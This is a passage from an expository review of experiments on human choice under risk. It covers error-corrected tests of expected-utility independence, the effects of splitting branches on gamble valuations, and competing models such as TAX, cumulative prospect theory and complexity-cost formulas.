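where f is the observed frequency of a response pattern and q the frequency that the model predicts. If the axiom holds, the difference in G between the two fits approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so a difference above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. This test can also detect violations that are equally common in both directions, which the usual comparison of switches cannot.

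### The Kiel study

Birnbaum and colleagues applied this test at the University of Kiel to 54 undergraduates, most of them studying economics or business. Each student completed four booklets containing the same 44 choices, for a total of 176 responses. The choices included 11 tests of independence conditions, nine of them in both coalesced and canonical split form. The gambles came from earlier studies that had reported high violation rates, with prizes adjusted to give an average expected value of about €12.

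The table shows the estimated percentage of students whose true preferences violated each condition. The first figure is for RS′, the usual direction in the Allais and common ratio tests, and the second is for SR′. "n.s." means the test did not reject the condition at the 5% level.

| Test | What changes between the choices | Coalesced | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais 1 | A shared .4 chance of €0 becomes €44 | 30%, 2% | 0%, 20% |
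| Allais 2 | A shared .89 chance of €0 becomes €16 | 10%, 0% | 5%, 3% |
| Allais 3 | A shared .8 chance of €0 becomes €19 | 16%, 21% | 0%, 24% |
| Allais 4 | A shared .1 chance of €21 becomes €42 | 29%, 1% | 2%, 1% (n.s.) |
| Common ratio 1 | Chances of winning rise 50-fold | 64%, 0% | 46%, 0% |
| Common ratio 2 | Chances of winning triple | 20%, 0% | 1%, 2% (n.s.) |
| Upper tail independence | A shared .25 chance of €60 becomes €33 | 52%, 1% | 0%, 1% (n.s.) |
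| Lower tail independence | A shared .75 chance of €1 becomes €33 | 14%, 0% (n.s.) | 1%, 0% (n.s.) |
| Upper cumulative independence | As defined earlier | 13%, 8% (n.s.) | 2%, 9% (n.s.) |
| Lower distribution independence | The probability of a shared lowest prize falls from .6 to .1 | 0%, 0% (n.s.) | – |
| Upper distribution independence | The probability of a shared highest prize falls from .6 to .1 | 3%, 2% (n.s.) | – |

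Response errors do not explain the classic paradoxes. All six Allais and common ratio tests rejected expected utility when the gambles were presented in coalesced form. In Allais 3, violations were almost equally common in both directions, so comparing the number of switches in each direction would probably have missed them.

Splitting the branches removed two of the six effects, left only a small one in Allais 2, and reversed the effects in Allais 1 and Allais 3. The two reversals are not independent evidence because the tests share their first choice. Even so, the reversal in Allais 3 matches the one in Leland and colleagues' transparent frames and makes unequal errors a less likely explanation of their result.

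The remaining test, Common ratio 1, uses the same gambles as the opening example, with prizes in euros. In split form, 46% of students still showed the usual pattern, while 44% preferred the safe gamble both times. CPT predicts the usual pattern in both forms. TAX predicts it only in coalesced form, and predicts the safe gamble both times in split form. Each model therefore fits slightly less than half the students.

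The result for upper tail independence is harder for CPT. This condition says that if two gambles have the same chance of the same best prize, changing that prize in both should not reverse the preference, provided it stays the best. All rank-dependent models imply it. The choices were

S = (€60, .25; €15, .02; €0, .73) or R = (€60, .25; €33, .01; €0, .74)

S′ = (€33, .25; €15, .02; €0, .73) or R′ = (€33, .26; €0, .74)

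An estimated 52% of students truly preferred R and S′. The violations disappeared when the branches matched, because the choices then tested comonotonic branch independence, which CPT and TAX both satisfy. TAX does not fully explain the coalesced result, because with its prior parameters it predicts a narrow preference for R′ in the second choice. It does predict the violation if u(x) = x^.6, an exponent close to one of the medians mentioned earlier.

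The evidence against cumulative independence was weaker than in earlier experiments. The observed violation rate in coalesced form was 37%, close to the 40% that Birnbaum, Patton and Lott had found with the same gambles. But the estimated error rates were .13 and .22, and after correction only 13% of students had the forbidden pattern. Birnbaum and Navarrete's students made each choice only once, so errors may have inflated those totals for cumulative independence too. The Kiel study had only 54 students and one set of gambles, so it could easily have missed a modest violation. Its results do count against the prior version of TAX, which predicts the forbidden pattern here, because an estimated 66% of students preferred the risky gamble both times.

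Under distribution independence, changing the probability of a shared branch should not affect the preference when the other two branches are equally likely. In the lower test, CPT with its published parameters predicts a switch from R to S′. The estimate for this pattern was zero, and 94% of students preferred the safe gamble in both choices.

Birnbaum and colleagues also compared the two forms of each choice directly and rejected coalescing in nine of 14 tests. Most of the shifts agreed with TAX, but two were in the opposite direction. One of these two was the largest shift in the experiment, with 40% of students switching from S′ to R′ when the second upper tail choice was split. The journal version, Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider (2017), reports more than one experiment and reaches similar conclusions about errors and splitting.

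Another way to reduce the effect of errors is to analyze only the choices that people make consistently. Schmidt and Neugebauer (2007) kept only choices in which a person had picked the same gamble three times in a row, and found far fewer violations of independence. A person with an error rate of .1 makes the same mistake three times in a row only once in a thousand, so consistent choices usually reflect true preferences. But the filter also tends to remove the choices of people who are close to indifferent, where a small effect of wording is most likely to show up.

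### Errors within one person

The Kiel estimates describe a group, but Birnbaum and Bahra used the model to study individuals. They gave each of 102 students many blocks of choices over two sessions a week apart. Here, p is the proportion of blocks in which one person truly has a given preference. The researchers treated the two dominance choices in each block, which had the better gamble in opposite positions, as repetitions of each other.

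Two invented participants show why a raw percentage can mislead. Each completes 20 blocks:

| | Violated dominance twice | Once | Never | Violations overall | Estimated e | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 blocks | 9 | 9 | 33% | .34 | 0 |
| Joe | 4 blocks | 4 | 12 | 30% | .11 | .24 |

Jane reverses her answer in 45% of blocks, which gives an error rate of .34. Someone who always preferred the better gamble but made errors at that rate would violate dominance twice in .34² of blocks, or about 2.3 out of 20. Jane does so in two, so all her violations could be errors. Joe violates dominance less often than Jane but rarely contradicts himself within a block. At his error rate, errors alone would produce about one double violation in 80 blocks, but he has four in 20. He must have truly preferred the worse gamble in some blocks, perhaps before he learned to recognize dominance.

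Among the real students, the median estimates were .88 for p and .17 for e. Eighty-six of the 102 had an estimated p above zero, and 39 had an estimated p of 1, meaning that they preferred the dominated gamble throughout.

The tests of restricted branch independence used the graded series described earlier. When the safe prizes were $30 and $35 and the risky ones $5 and $95, the median student chose the risky gamble 24% of the time if both gambles also contained $2, and 94% of the time if they contained $98. An error rate below one half could not produce this reversal in someone whose preference was the same in both choices. Seventy-five students switched significantly more often in the SR′ direction, as TAX predicts, and only one switched significantly more often in the RS′ direction, as CPT predicts. That student violated dominance in 30 of 32 choices, which CPT does not allow. The only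 students whose choices were compatible with CPT also satisfied expected utility, which is a special case of both CPT and TAX.

A few students always took the safe gamble or always took the risky one, whatever the prizes. Birnbaum and Bahra think some of them would have violated branch independence if the series had covered a wider range of prizes.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes no particular theory of preference and allows intransitive preferences and violations of coalescing. The form used here assumes that people who truly prefer R make errors as often as people who truly prefer S, and that one error does not make another more likely. The rule that errors cannot reverse a majority depends on equal error rates. If people with a weak preference for S made many errors and people with a strong preference for R made none, a true majority for S could appear as a majority for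 R.

Wilcox (2024) observes in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment* that researchers usually assume choices are independent once they have allowed for a person's preferences. The true and error model assumes independent errors but not independent answers, because a person's preferences may change between blocks. Michel Regenwetter and co-workers instead treat each answer as an independent draw from a fixed mixture of preferences. In Birnbaum and Bahra's data, among students whose estimated p lay strictly between 0 and 1, 34 repeated a violation within a block more often than independent draws would predict, and 12 did so less often. Defenders of independent draws dispute the statistical tests Birnbaum has used against their approach.

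The model also poorly fitted the dominance choices of seven of the 102 students. One student violated dominance 20 times in 21 blocks on one of the two choices and three times on the other. The poor fit may have come from treating the two choices as repetitions, since the better gamble has more visible advantages in one than in the other.

The model's main limitation for studying framing effects is that it separates random errors from consistent answers without identifying what causes the consistency. Someone who misreads a display the same way every time will look like someone with a stable preference. Repeating the choices can therefore show that a violation of dominance is more than carelessness, but experimenters still have to change the form or format to find out whether the violation depends on the description.

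### Practical safeguards

Counterbalancing the positions of the gambles protects the estimates against a habit of choosing by position. If the positions never change, a person who always picks the gamble on the left chooses the same gamble every time, and the estimates show a stable preference. When the gambles swap sides, that person's choices reverse, and the habit shows up as error or a poor fit. The Kiel booklets varied the positions across the four repetitions.

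Repetitions should also be far enough apart that people decide afresh. If people remember an earlier answer and repeat it, the estimated error rate will be too low, and a repeated slip will look like a true preference. In Birnbaum and Bahra's second study, at least 107 other choices separated any two presentations of the same choice. The Kiel students received each new booklet only after finishing the previous one, each booklet had a different order, and no two successive choices tested the same condition. For half the students, each booklet contained only one form, coalesced or split, while the other half saw both forms mixed.

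Practice trials reduce misunderstandings, which repeating the questions cannot detect because people may misunderstand them the same way each time. Before starting, the Kiel students answered four questions in which one gamble was plainly better, and an experimenter checked their answers. In Birnbaum and Bahra's second study, students who chose a plainly worse gamble in practice had to explain why. If they did not notice the mistake themselves, they reread the instructions and repeated the warm-up.

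Check trials during the experiment measure attention. Each Kiel booklet contained two, and the students chose the worse gamble in seven of 432 answers (1.6%). But error rates on easy choices are a poor predictor of error rates on harder ones. The same students had estimated error rates of up to .22 in the tests of independence.

Both experiments gave participants a reason to choose carefully. At Kiel, every student played one of their 176 choices, drawn at random, and earned €19.14 on average, including a €5 fee for attending. Birnbaum and Bahra drew ten participants to play one choice each. Paying for a single random choice stops people from offsetting a risk in one choice with caution in another. However, it also turns the whole experiment into one large gamble, so people who violate independence may choose differently than they would if each choice were the only one.

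### Letting people learn or revise

Repeated choices also give people practice. If violations become rarer during an experiment, people may have changed their preferences or may only be making fewer slips. The true and error model can distinguish these explanations, because the first changes p and the second changes e. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2015) examined the effect of practice in *The Impact of Learning by Thought on Violations of Independence and Coalescing*, where learning by thought means learning from repeated decisions without seeing their outcomes.

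In Birnbaum and Bahra's experiment, this kind of practice slightly reduced violations of dominance. Among students who completed at least ten blocks, violations fell from 69% in the first two blocks to 60% in the ninth and tenth, and they did not fall further among those who went on to 20 blocks or more. From the first block to the last, the number of violations fell for 29 students, rose for 25 and stayed the same for 48. Violations also persisted in the 2025 experiment by Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum, even after participants were trained to split branches.

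In a revision experiment, researchers also tell people that their choices conflict with an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to follow, then let them reconsider choices that broke those axioms. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. The reasoning behind such designs, as described in *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025), is that if people revise a choice once they know about the conflict, the axiom has normative appeal even if it describes their behavior poorly.

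Savage revised his Allais choices after seeing that they conflicted with his own axiom, but a revision does not show that the first answer was a random slip. Someone may have held the original preference consistently and then found an argument against it, or may have switched to the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. Experimenters could test whether the first answer was stable by presenting the same choice again before revealing the conflict.

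### Testing all the axioms of expected utility together

Most experiments on independence assume transitivity and dominance. Dembo and colleagues tested all the axioms of expected utility on each person, using a task in which people divide a budget instead of choosing between two gambles. Each of 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA made 50 decisions about how much to buy of each of three securities, whose prices varied from decision to decision. The students chose by clicking on a graph of the affordable combinations. The computer would then select one security at random, with equal probabilities, to pay one token per unit held. One of the 50 decisions determined each student's earnings.

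This design can reveal violations of dominance in a single decision. Suppose two securities are equally likely to pay out and are priced at 1 and 2 per unit. Buying one unit of the cheaper security and two of the more expensive one costs 5, while buying two of the cheaper and one of the more expensive costs 4 and gives the same chances of winning the same amounts. A buyer who makes the first purchase violates dominance, because they could have made the second and spent the money saved on more of both securities.

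Dembo and colleagues assessed consistency with an index proposed by the economist Sydney Afriat. It measures how far one must shrink a person's budgets before their choices fit a given theory. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and a score of .9 means the person may be wasting as much as 10% of the budget. The researchers calculated three scores for each student, and each requirement in the table includes the ones above it.

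| Requirement | Median score | Students above .95 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices maximize some increasing utility function | .97 | 63% |
| The utility function also respects stochastic dominance | .90 | 28% |
| The utility function also has the expected utility form | .87 | 16% |

The last step, testing independence, lowered the scores only slightly. For 143 of the 168 students (85%), the drop from a perfect score to the dominance score was larger than the further drop to the expected utility score. When the researchers repeatedly drew random halves of each student's decisions, the difference was significant at the 1% level for 142 students. Theories that relax independence but keep ordering and dominance can therefore fit these data only slightly better than expected utility does.

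Theories that give up only transitivity, including regret theory, do not explain the violations either. With three securities, choices can form a cycle without any two of them directly contradicting each other. But every student whose choices contained a cycle also made at least two choices that directly contradicted each other, which no complete preference can explain, even an intransitive one.

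The comparison is biased because random mistakes lower the ordering and dominance scores before independence enters the calculation. Dembo and colleagues therefore simulated people who chose at random but reached a given dominance score. The shortfall from ordering and dominance exceeded the shortfall from independence for only 4% of simulated people with scores above .95, compared with 66% of real students in that range. So the students were closer to expected utility than random choices with the same dominance score would have been. But the experiment did not repeat identical budgets, so it cannot divide the remaining shortfall into random slips and stable violations the way the true and error model does.

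These failures of dominance also have a different cause from the choice of gamble J over gamble I. The display always showed three equally likely branches, so no branches were coalesced. In this design, TAX gives the three branches fixed weights by rank and satisfies dominance, as CPT does. The equal probabilities also exclude the Allais and common ratio choices, which depend on changing the probabilities of the prizes. A small departure from independence here is therefore compatible with the large violations found at Kiel. In a smaller dataset from 46 people who faced two securities with unequal probabilities, departures from independence were about as large as those from ordering and dominance.

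## Explaining why splitting a branch changes choices

Random errors do not explain the effect of splitting a branch. The Kiel study still found the effect after correcting for them, and Birnbaum found it in every display format he tried. Several other explanations remain, and they differ on whether the effect comes from people's preferences, their mistakes or the way a choice is laid out.

### What each explanation predicts

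The gamble ($30, .4; $20, .6), from an experiment described below, is convenient for comparing them. Suppose an experimenter splits one of its branches into pieces with exactly the same prize. The table shows what the gamble is worth in cash after the split.

| Explanation | Coalesced | $30 branch split into .2 and .2 | $20 branch split into .3 and .3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAX | $22.86 | $23.61 | $21.90 |
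| Original prospect theory, without editing | $20.06 | $25.05 | $23.80 |
| Counting branches | $24.20 | $24.53 | $23.87 |
| Cost for each branch shown | – | Falls | Falls |
| Cost for each different prize | – | No change | No change |
| CPT | $23.64 | $23.64 | $23.64 |

*TAX and the two versions of prospect theory have their published parameters.*

In TAX, splitting a branch gives its prize more total weight, which raises the gamble's value when the prize is good and lowers it when the prize is poor. This effect is a preference in the sense that it is a stable part of how a person values gambles, but the model does not imply that people would defend it if someone pointed it out.

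The equation of original prospect theory also gives two small branches more weight than one large one. But its weights need not add to 1, so extra weight on the $20 does not reduce the weight on the $30, and splitting either branch raises the gamble's value. The evidence on lower branches counts against this prediction. Glöckner, Renerte and Schmidt (2020) review earlier experiments in *Violations of coalescing in parametric utility measurement* and report that splitting the best branch tends to make a gamble more attractive, while splitting the worst branch tends to make it less attractive.

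Another possibility is that people fail to add the probabilities. Someone who does not combine .3 and .3 has to judge by something else, perhaps the number of branches. This is Weber's suggestion that people notice how many ways they can win a gamble. A formula called prospective reference utility represents this by mixing the stated probabilities with equal chances for every branch. The table gives the equal chances a fifth of the weight, an arbitrary figure. On this account the effect is a mistake, but it has the same direction as in TAX, so direction alone is not enough to distinguish the two accounts.

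Poor arithmetic probably doesn't cause the effect, given the results of the "at least x" format. Glöckner and colleagues also point to Birnbaum's finding that violations persist among people with doctorates who know the research on decision making. Neither result rules out the possibility that people count branches, since a person can know that .3 and .3 make .6 and still be swayed by seeing two winning branches.

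Guhling and Römeis found that splitting a column once shifted choices by 19.5 percentage points, a second split of the same column added only 6 or 7 more, and further splits added little. Both TAX and counting predict that each further split adds less. In an example from their paper, one option pays 20 with probability .4 and the other pays 15 with probability .6. As the .6 column is divided into two, three and four equal parts, under TAX, the second option's value rises relative to the first's by 3.2, then 1.8, then 1.2. The observed gains shrank faster, although values and choice percentages are only loosely comparable.

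Neither account explains why moving one piece to the far right of the table weakened the effect. Guhling and Römeis therefore add a position weight to the counting formula, giving more weight to columns further left. A column's position gives no information about the gamble, so this part of the effect is an artefact of presentation.

The two remaining explanations concern difficulty. The first is that unmatched gambles are hard to compare, and splitting changes choices by making the comparison easier. This explanation also treats the effect as an artefact, and it predicts no change when a person values one gamble alone. The second is that people dislike complicated gambles. Enke and Shubatt separate two versions of this idea. People may systematically undervalue complex gambles, which resembles a preference, or complexity may make their judgments noisier and so produce errors. The predictions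 also depend on what counts as complex. If each branch on the page adds complexity, every split should make a gamble less attractive, but if only different prizes add complexity, an exact split should have no effect.

### Probability weighting in split form

Glöckner and colleagues favor the explanation that comparison is difficult. They argue that presenting gambles in coalesced form produces part of what looks like probability weighting. To test this, they reanalyzed the Kiel data described in the previous section, which cover 14 choices with 3,024 answers in each form. Their results are therefore not independent of the Kiel estimates.

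They fitted expected utility and rank-dependent utility to the two sets of answers separately. One of their weighting functions, proposed by the psychologist Drazen Prelec, is

W(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^γ]

The probability weighting function is a straight line when γ is 1, which makes rank-dependent utility the same as expected utility. The estimate of γ was .840 (standard error .020) in coalesced form and .998 (standard error .029) in split form. With these estimates, a .01 chance gets a weight of .027 in coalesced form and .010 in split form.

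The next table compares how well the models fit, using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. Lower values are better, and a difference above 10 is strong evidence for the model with the lower value.

| Model | Coalesced | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3,870 | 3,816 |
| Rank-dependent utility with Prelec's function | 3,689 | 3,804 |

Adding a weighting function improved the fit by 181 points in coalesced form but by only 12 in split form. In a subset of the choices where the splits were directly comparable, the gains were 85 points and zero, respectively. Glöckner and colleagues conclude that probability weighting results more from "processing difficulties" than from an ingrained feature of people.

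Opposite violations of expected utility can average out to a straight line, so the estimate of .998 does not show that the students followed expected utility in split form. In that form, some Kiel students showed a reversed Allais pattern, which requires γ above 1, and 46% showed the usual common ratio pattern in one test, which requires γ below 1.

The result also depends on the choice of curve. A two-parameter version of Prelec's function, which multiplies (−ln p)^γ by a second parameter δ, fitted the combined data better (7,483 against 7,538). The estimates of δ were 6.24 for coalesced choices and 3.23 for split ones. With the formula as printed, an even chance gets a weight of .01 in coalesced form and .11 in split form. The split curve is closer to linear, but both are far from it. Glöckner and colleagues advise caution about these shapes.

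The split choices were less predictable than the coalesced choices, with best-model scores of 3,779 and 3,689 respectively. One might expect the opposite if matching made choices easier. The effect of splitting also remained when Glöckner and colleagues controlled for the number of branches and prizes, so a simple aversion to long descriptions does not explain it. They did not fit TAX, which also predicts different choices in the two forms. The study therefore shows that estimates of probability weighting depend on the form, but not whether difficulty or branch weighting is responsible.

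### Splitting a gamble that people value alone

Valuing gambles one at a time avoids the need to compare them. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, did this by measuring certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a gamble. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, summarize the results of that experiment.

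Bernheim and Sprenger presented the gamble ($30, .4; $20, .6) both as written and with the .6 chance of $20 split into two .3 chances. The certainty equivalents were essentially the same. They then moved the two $20 prizes slightly apart, to $19.50 and $20.50. This left the expected value at $24, but the average certainty equivalent fell by 47 cents, with a standard error of 11 cents. Moving the prizes further apart, as far as $17 and $23, made little additional difference. Splitting the $30 prize in the same way had a similar but smaller effect.

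Of the explanations in the first table, only the one that lowers a gamble's value for each different prize predicts these results. TAX predicts almost the reverse. Under its prior parameters, the exact split should lower the value by 97 cents, and separating the prizes should then lower it by only 8 cents more. CPT predicts no change from the exact split and almost none from the small separation. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people may prefer gambles with fewer prizes because such gambles are easier to understand. They see the appeal of a sure amount, which has only one prize, as a special case of this preference.

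This test followed a larger experiment on whether a prize's rank affects its weight. Participants saw gambles with a .3 chance of $24, a chance of $18 and a chance of a third prize X. The experimenters raised the $24 by $5 and measured how much the $18 had to be reduced to cancel the improvement. Moving X from below $24 to above it turns the $24 from the best prize into the middle one. Under conventional estimates of CPT, this should have made the required reduction 22% to 46% smaller. The measured changes were between −3% and +3%.

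That result is as hard to reconcile with TAX as with CPT. When X has a probability of .4, TAX with its prior parameters implies that the cancelling amount should rise from $1.61 to $3.39. The amount did not change, as restricted branch independence predicts, although Birnbaum's paired choices have repeatedly violated that property.

### The dispute over the experiment

The criticism began within weeks of publication. In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger’s Experiment*, Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) argued that the experiment had measured heuristics, not preferences. Peter Wakker, one of the four coauthors, developed this argument in a published comment, *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023).

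Most of Wakker's objections concern the larger experiment. The changes in prizes were only a few dollars, so participants had little reason to think hard about them. The display made it easy to cancel the shared prize X, which would hide any effect of rank. The calculation also requires utility to be roughly linear over the changes used, and Wakker complains that Bernheim and Sprenger claimed it was valid more generally.

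Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated the second objection. In another task they raised X and lowered both other prizes, so that nothing was left to cancel, and again found no sign of the effect CPT predicts. A 2022 follow-up by Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger addressed concerns about comprehension, the number of tasks and the stakes, and rank still made no detectable difference. Wakker replies that the follow-up mostly raised the prizes rather than the differences between them, which give people a reason to choose carefully. He adds that failing to find an effect is weak evidence without an analysis of how small an effect the experiment could have detected.

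In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* (Wakker, 2024), Wakker quotes Bernheim and Sprenger's 2023 response to rebut it. They had objected that his count of hundreds of choices treated every line of a price list as a separate decision, when the main experiment had 28 lists. They had also argued that their payoff differences were similar to those in an earlier experiment that Wakker had held up as a model. Wakker conceded that he had mistaken that experiment's Dutch guilders for euros, but recalculated its average difference as about $13, compared with $5 in most of the follow-up.

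These objections are weaker against the splitting test. The test had no second gamble with a shared prize to cancel, and the comparison of certainty equivalents does not rely on a fitted weighting function. If participants had ignored small differences between prizes, moving two prizes apart by 50 cents each should have had no effect, but it lowered the average valuation by 47 cents.

One objection does change what the test shows about original prospect theory. Bernheim and Sprenger used the equation that weights every prize separately, which predicts a higher value when the two $20 prizes differ slightly. Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky used a different rule for gambles with only gains. They set aside the smallest prize as certain and applied decision weights to what could be won on top of it. Under a natural extension of that rule to three prizes, splitting the $20 branch leaves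 the value of this gamble almost unchanged. The 47-cent fall contradicts both rules, but the prediction of the rule Kahneman and Tversky intended is much closer to it.

Wakker's strongest argument on splitting is that studies don't usually find an aversion to more outcomes. He regards an exact split, with identical outcomes, as the pure test of how the perceived number of outcomes affects value. He counts three papers in which people mostly disliked additional outcomes, nine in which they mostly liked them and five with mixed results. His rejoinder says that Bernheim and Sprenger treat exact splits as framing, separate from the complexity they had in mind.

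The count is hard to interpret because it combines splits of good and poor branches, which TAX predicts will have opposite effects. Wakker notes that Birnbaum's theories explain why the direction varies. The count also combines different tasks. In three of the five papers with mixed results (the Kiel study, Schmidt and Seidl's experiment, and Birnbaum's Allais dissection), participants chose between two gambles.

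### Why choices and certainty equivalents might disagree

In paired choices, by contrast, exact splits have large effects, both in Birnbaum's dominance tests and in Guhling and Römeis's experiment. The difference might come from the task, the gambles or the measure.

The task is a plausible cause because a certainty equivalent involves only one gamble with several branches, so people can merge its identical prizes without matching them to the prizes of another gamble. Marley and Luce warned that direct choices encourage people to edit the gambles, and suggested that certainty equivalents may be the method least subject to this. But they also cautioned that people giving certainty equivalents may subtract the sure amount from every prize, which turns a gamble on gains into one with gains and losses.

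If the task explains the gap, splitting works mainly through comparison, as Glöckner and colleagues' account implies. Two earlier results suggest that comparison cannot be the whole explanation. Weber's nonstandard split removed the average Allais paradox even though it left no branches with equal probabilities to match. Birnbaum and Yeary found violations of dominance even in prices for single gambles. But those gambles had slightly different prizes on the split branches, such as $12 and $14, so the prices do not show that an exact split changes how people value a gamble on its own.

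The gambles also differ in their prizes. Bernheim and Sprenger's prizes were only $10 apart, so shifting a tenth of the total weight from one to the other changes the gamble's value by $1. In the dominance pairs, the same shift between $96 and $12 changes it by $8.40. Even so, the 97-cent effect that TAX predicts is twice the change that Bernheim and Sprenger detected when they separated the prizes. Bernheim and Sprenger's gambles also always paid something, whereas Guhling and Römeis's example and most Allais gambles include a chance of nothing. Guhling and Römeis cite work by Humphrey that connects splitting effects to an aversion to zero payoffs. That aversion cannot account for the dominance violations, because the smallest prize in those gambles is $12.

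A small change in value can reverse many choices when two gambles are close, so a shift of 20 percentage points in choices could correspond to a few cents in a certainty equivalent. But the difference in value was not small for Birnbaum and Navarrete's students, who offered an average of $7.98 more for the dominated gamble. Opposite changes, like those Birnbaum and Schmidt found when they split a sure $40, can also cancel out in an average. Similar changes in Bernheim and Sprenger's experiment would have left the average certainty equivalent unchanged.

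The task looks like the most promising of the three explanations, but the experiments changed too many things at once to establish this. A better test would ask the same people for both choices and certainty equivalents on exact splits of the same gambles, some with wide gaps between prizes.

### Putting complexity in a separate term

Several economists have built formal models on the idea that complexity reduces value. Indira Puri (2025) subtracts a cost that depends only on the number of different prizes:

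V(G) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) − κ(n)

Here n is the number of different prizes in gamble G, and κ(1) is 0. Her central axiom applies the independence condition of expected utility only to pairs of gambles with the same set of prizes. If two such gambles are each mixed with a third, the mixtures have equal numbers of prizes, so κ cannot affect which one is better. A further axiom makes κ increase with the number of prizes. Dong and Mononen also cite some evidence from outside the laboratory. Aaron Goodman and Puri found demand for simple two-outcome bets in a financial market even when cheaper alternatives dominated them.

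Dong and Mononen derive a more general formula,

V(G) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) − c(G)

where c depends on the probabilities of the different prizes but not on what the prizes are. They keep a form of branch independence, which they call branch cancellation, as an axiom. If two gambles share a branch, changing its prize in both must not reverse the preference, provided that the old and new prizes differ from every other prize in the two gambles. The formula satisfies this because the change adds the same amount to each side and leaves both costs alone.

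The proviso allows the Allais paradox. When the shared prize changes to $0, it merges with another chance of $0, and the list of probabilities gets shorter. The cost can then change by a different amount in each gamble.

A second axiom requires dominance between gambles with the same list of probabilities. With continuity conditions and a restriction on adding a common prize, the two axioms lead to the general formula. Additional axioms reduce it to Puri's version. Dong and Mononen also give a counterexample to Puri's original theorem, showing that her stated axioms allow preferences that her formula cannot represent.

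Their treatment of Bernheim and Sprenger's gamble uses Puri's version. With two $20 prizes that differ by ε in either direction, the values are

V₀ = .4u(30) + .6u(20) − κ(2)

V_ε = .4u(30) + .3u(20 + ε) + .3u(20 − ε) − κ(3)

A sure amount has no cost, so the utility of each certainty equivalent, x₀ or x_ε, equals the gamble's value. Subtracting gives

u(x₀) − u(x_ε) = κ(3) − κ(2) + .3[2u(20) − u(20 + ε) − u(20 − ε)]

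If utility is linear, the bracket is zero and the 47-cent fall comes entirely from adding a third prize. Bernheim and Sprenger estimated u(x) = x^.975, under which the bracket contributes a hundredth of a cent when ε is 50 cents and about a third of a cent when ε is $3. The formula therefore predicts a sudden fall followed by a nearly flat line, as in the data. It also predicts about the same fall when the $30 prize is split, but the observed effect there is smaller, which counts mildly against the formula.

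Other cost formulas also fit the 47 cents, such as one proportional to entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Separating the $20 prizes raises the entropy by .416, so a cost of $1.13 per unit of entropy would match the result. The two versions give different costs when the branch being split is small. If a gamble again went from two prizes to three, but by dividing a .1 chance evenly between two slightly different prizes, the split would cost 47 cents in Puri's version and only about 8 cents in the entropy version.

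Both models define a gamble by the total probability of each prize, so they give a coalesced gamble and its exact split form the same value. This agrees with Bernheim and Sprenger's certainty equivalents but not with the paired choices, which change when a branch is split. Counting every displayed branch would not fix this, because splitting a good branch would then lower the gamble's value.

A complexity cost cannot explain the best-known violation of dominance either. Gambles I and J both have three prizes, so Puri's complexity cost is the same for each and her formula ranks I higher. Dong and Mononen's general formula also ranks I higher when c is a true complexity cost, which they define by a condition called concavity. Under this condition, making the probabilities more even cannot lower the cost. The probabilities in J (.85, .10 and .05) are more even than those in I (.90, .05 and .05),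 so J's complexity cost is at least as high as I's, and its expected utility is lower. With linear utility, the entropy version could rank J higher only by adding at least $3.23 per unit of entropy, but fitting the certainty equivalents requires subtracting $1.13 per unit.

Branch cancellation also conflicts with the choices between S and R. The shared prize in those gambles changes from $2 to $110, and neither amount equals any other prize, so the axiom prohibits the SR′ pattern, which most of Birnbaum and Bahra's students showed. Dong and Mononen defend a stronger form of the axiom, which covers shared groups of branches, partly because 82% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said they wanted their choices to follow it, though this does not show that their choices do follow it.

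Rebei's model in *Entropic Decision Making* (2020) also uses entropy. It adds a term for the variance of the prizes and derives both terms from assumptions about how neurons represent a choice. Rebei cites earlier experiments for the view that violations of dominance and coalescing are genuine and not framing effects, and designed the model to reproduce them. The paper also gives a choice that contradicts TAX without any splitting. Most people prefer a .9 chance of $10 to a .1 chance of $90, but TAX values the first gamble at $5.49 and the second at $10.60. CPT with its published weighting function also wrongly predicts that people will prefer the second gamble.
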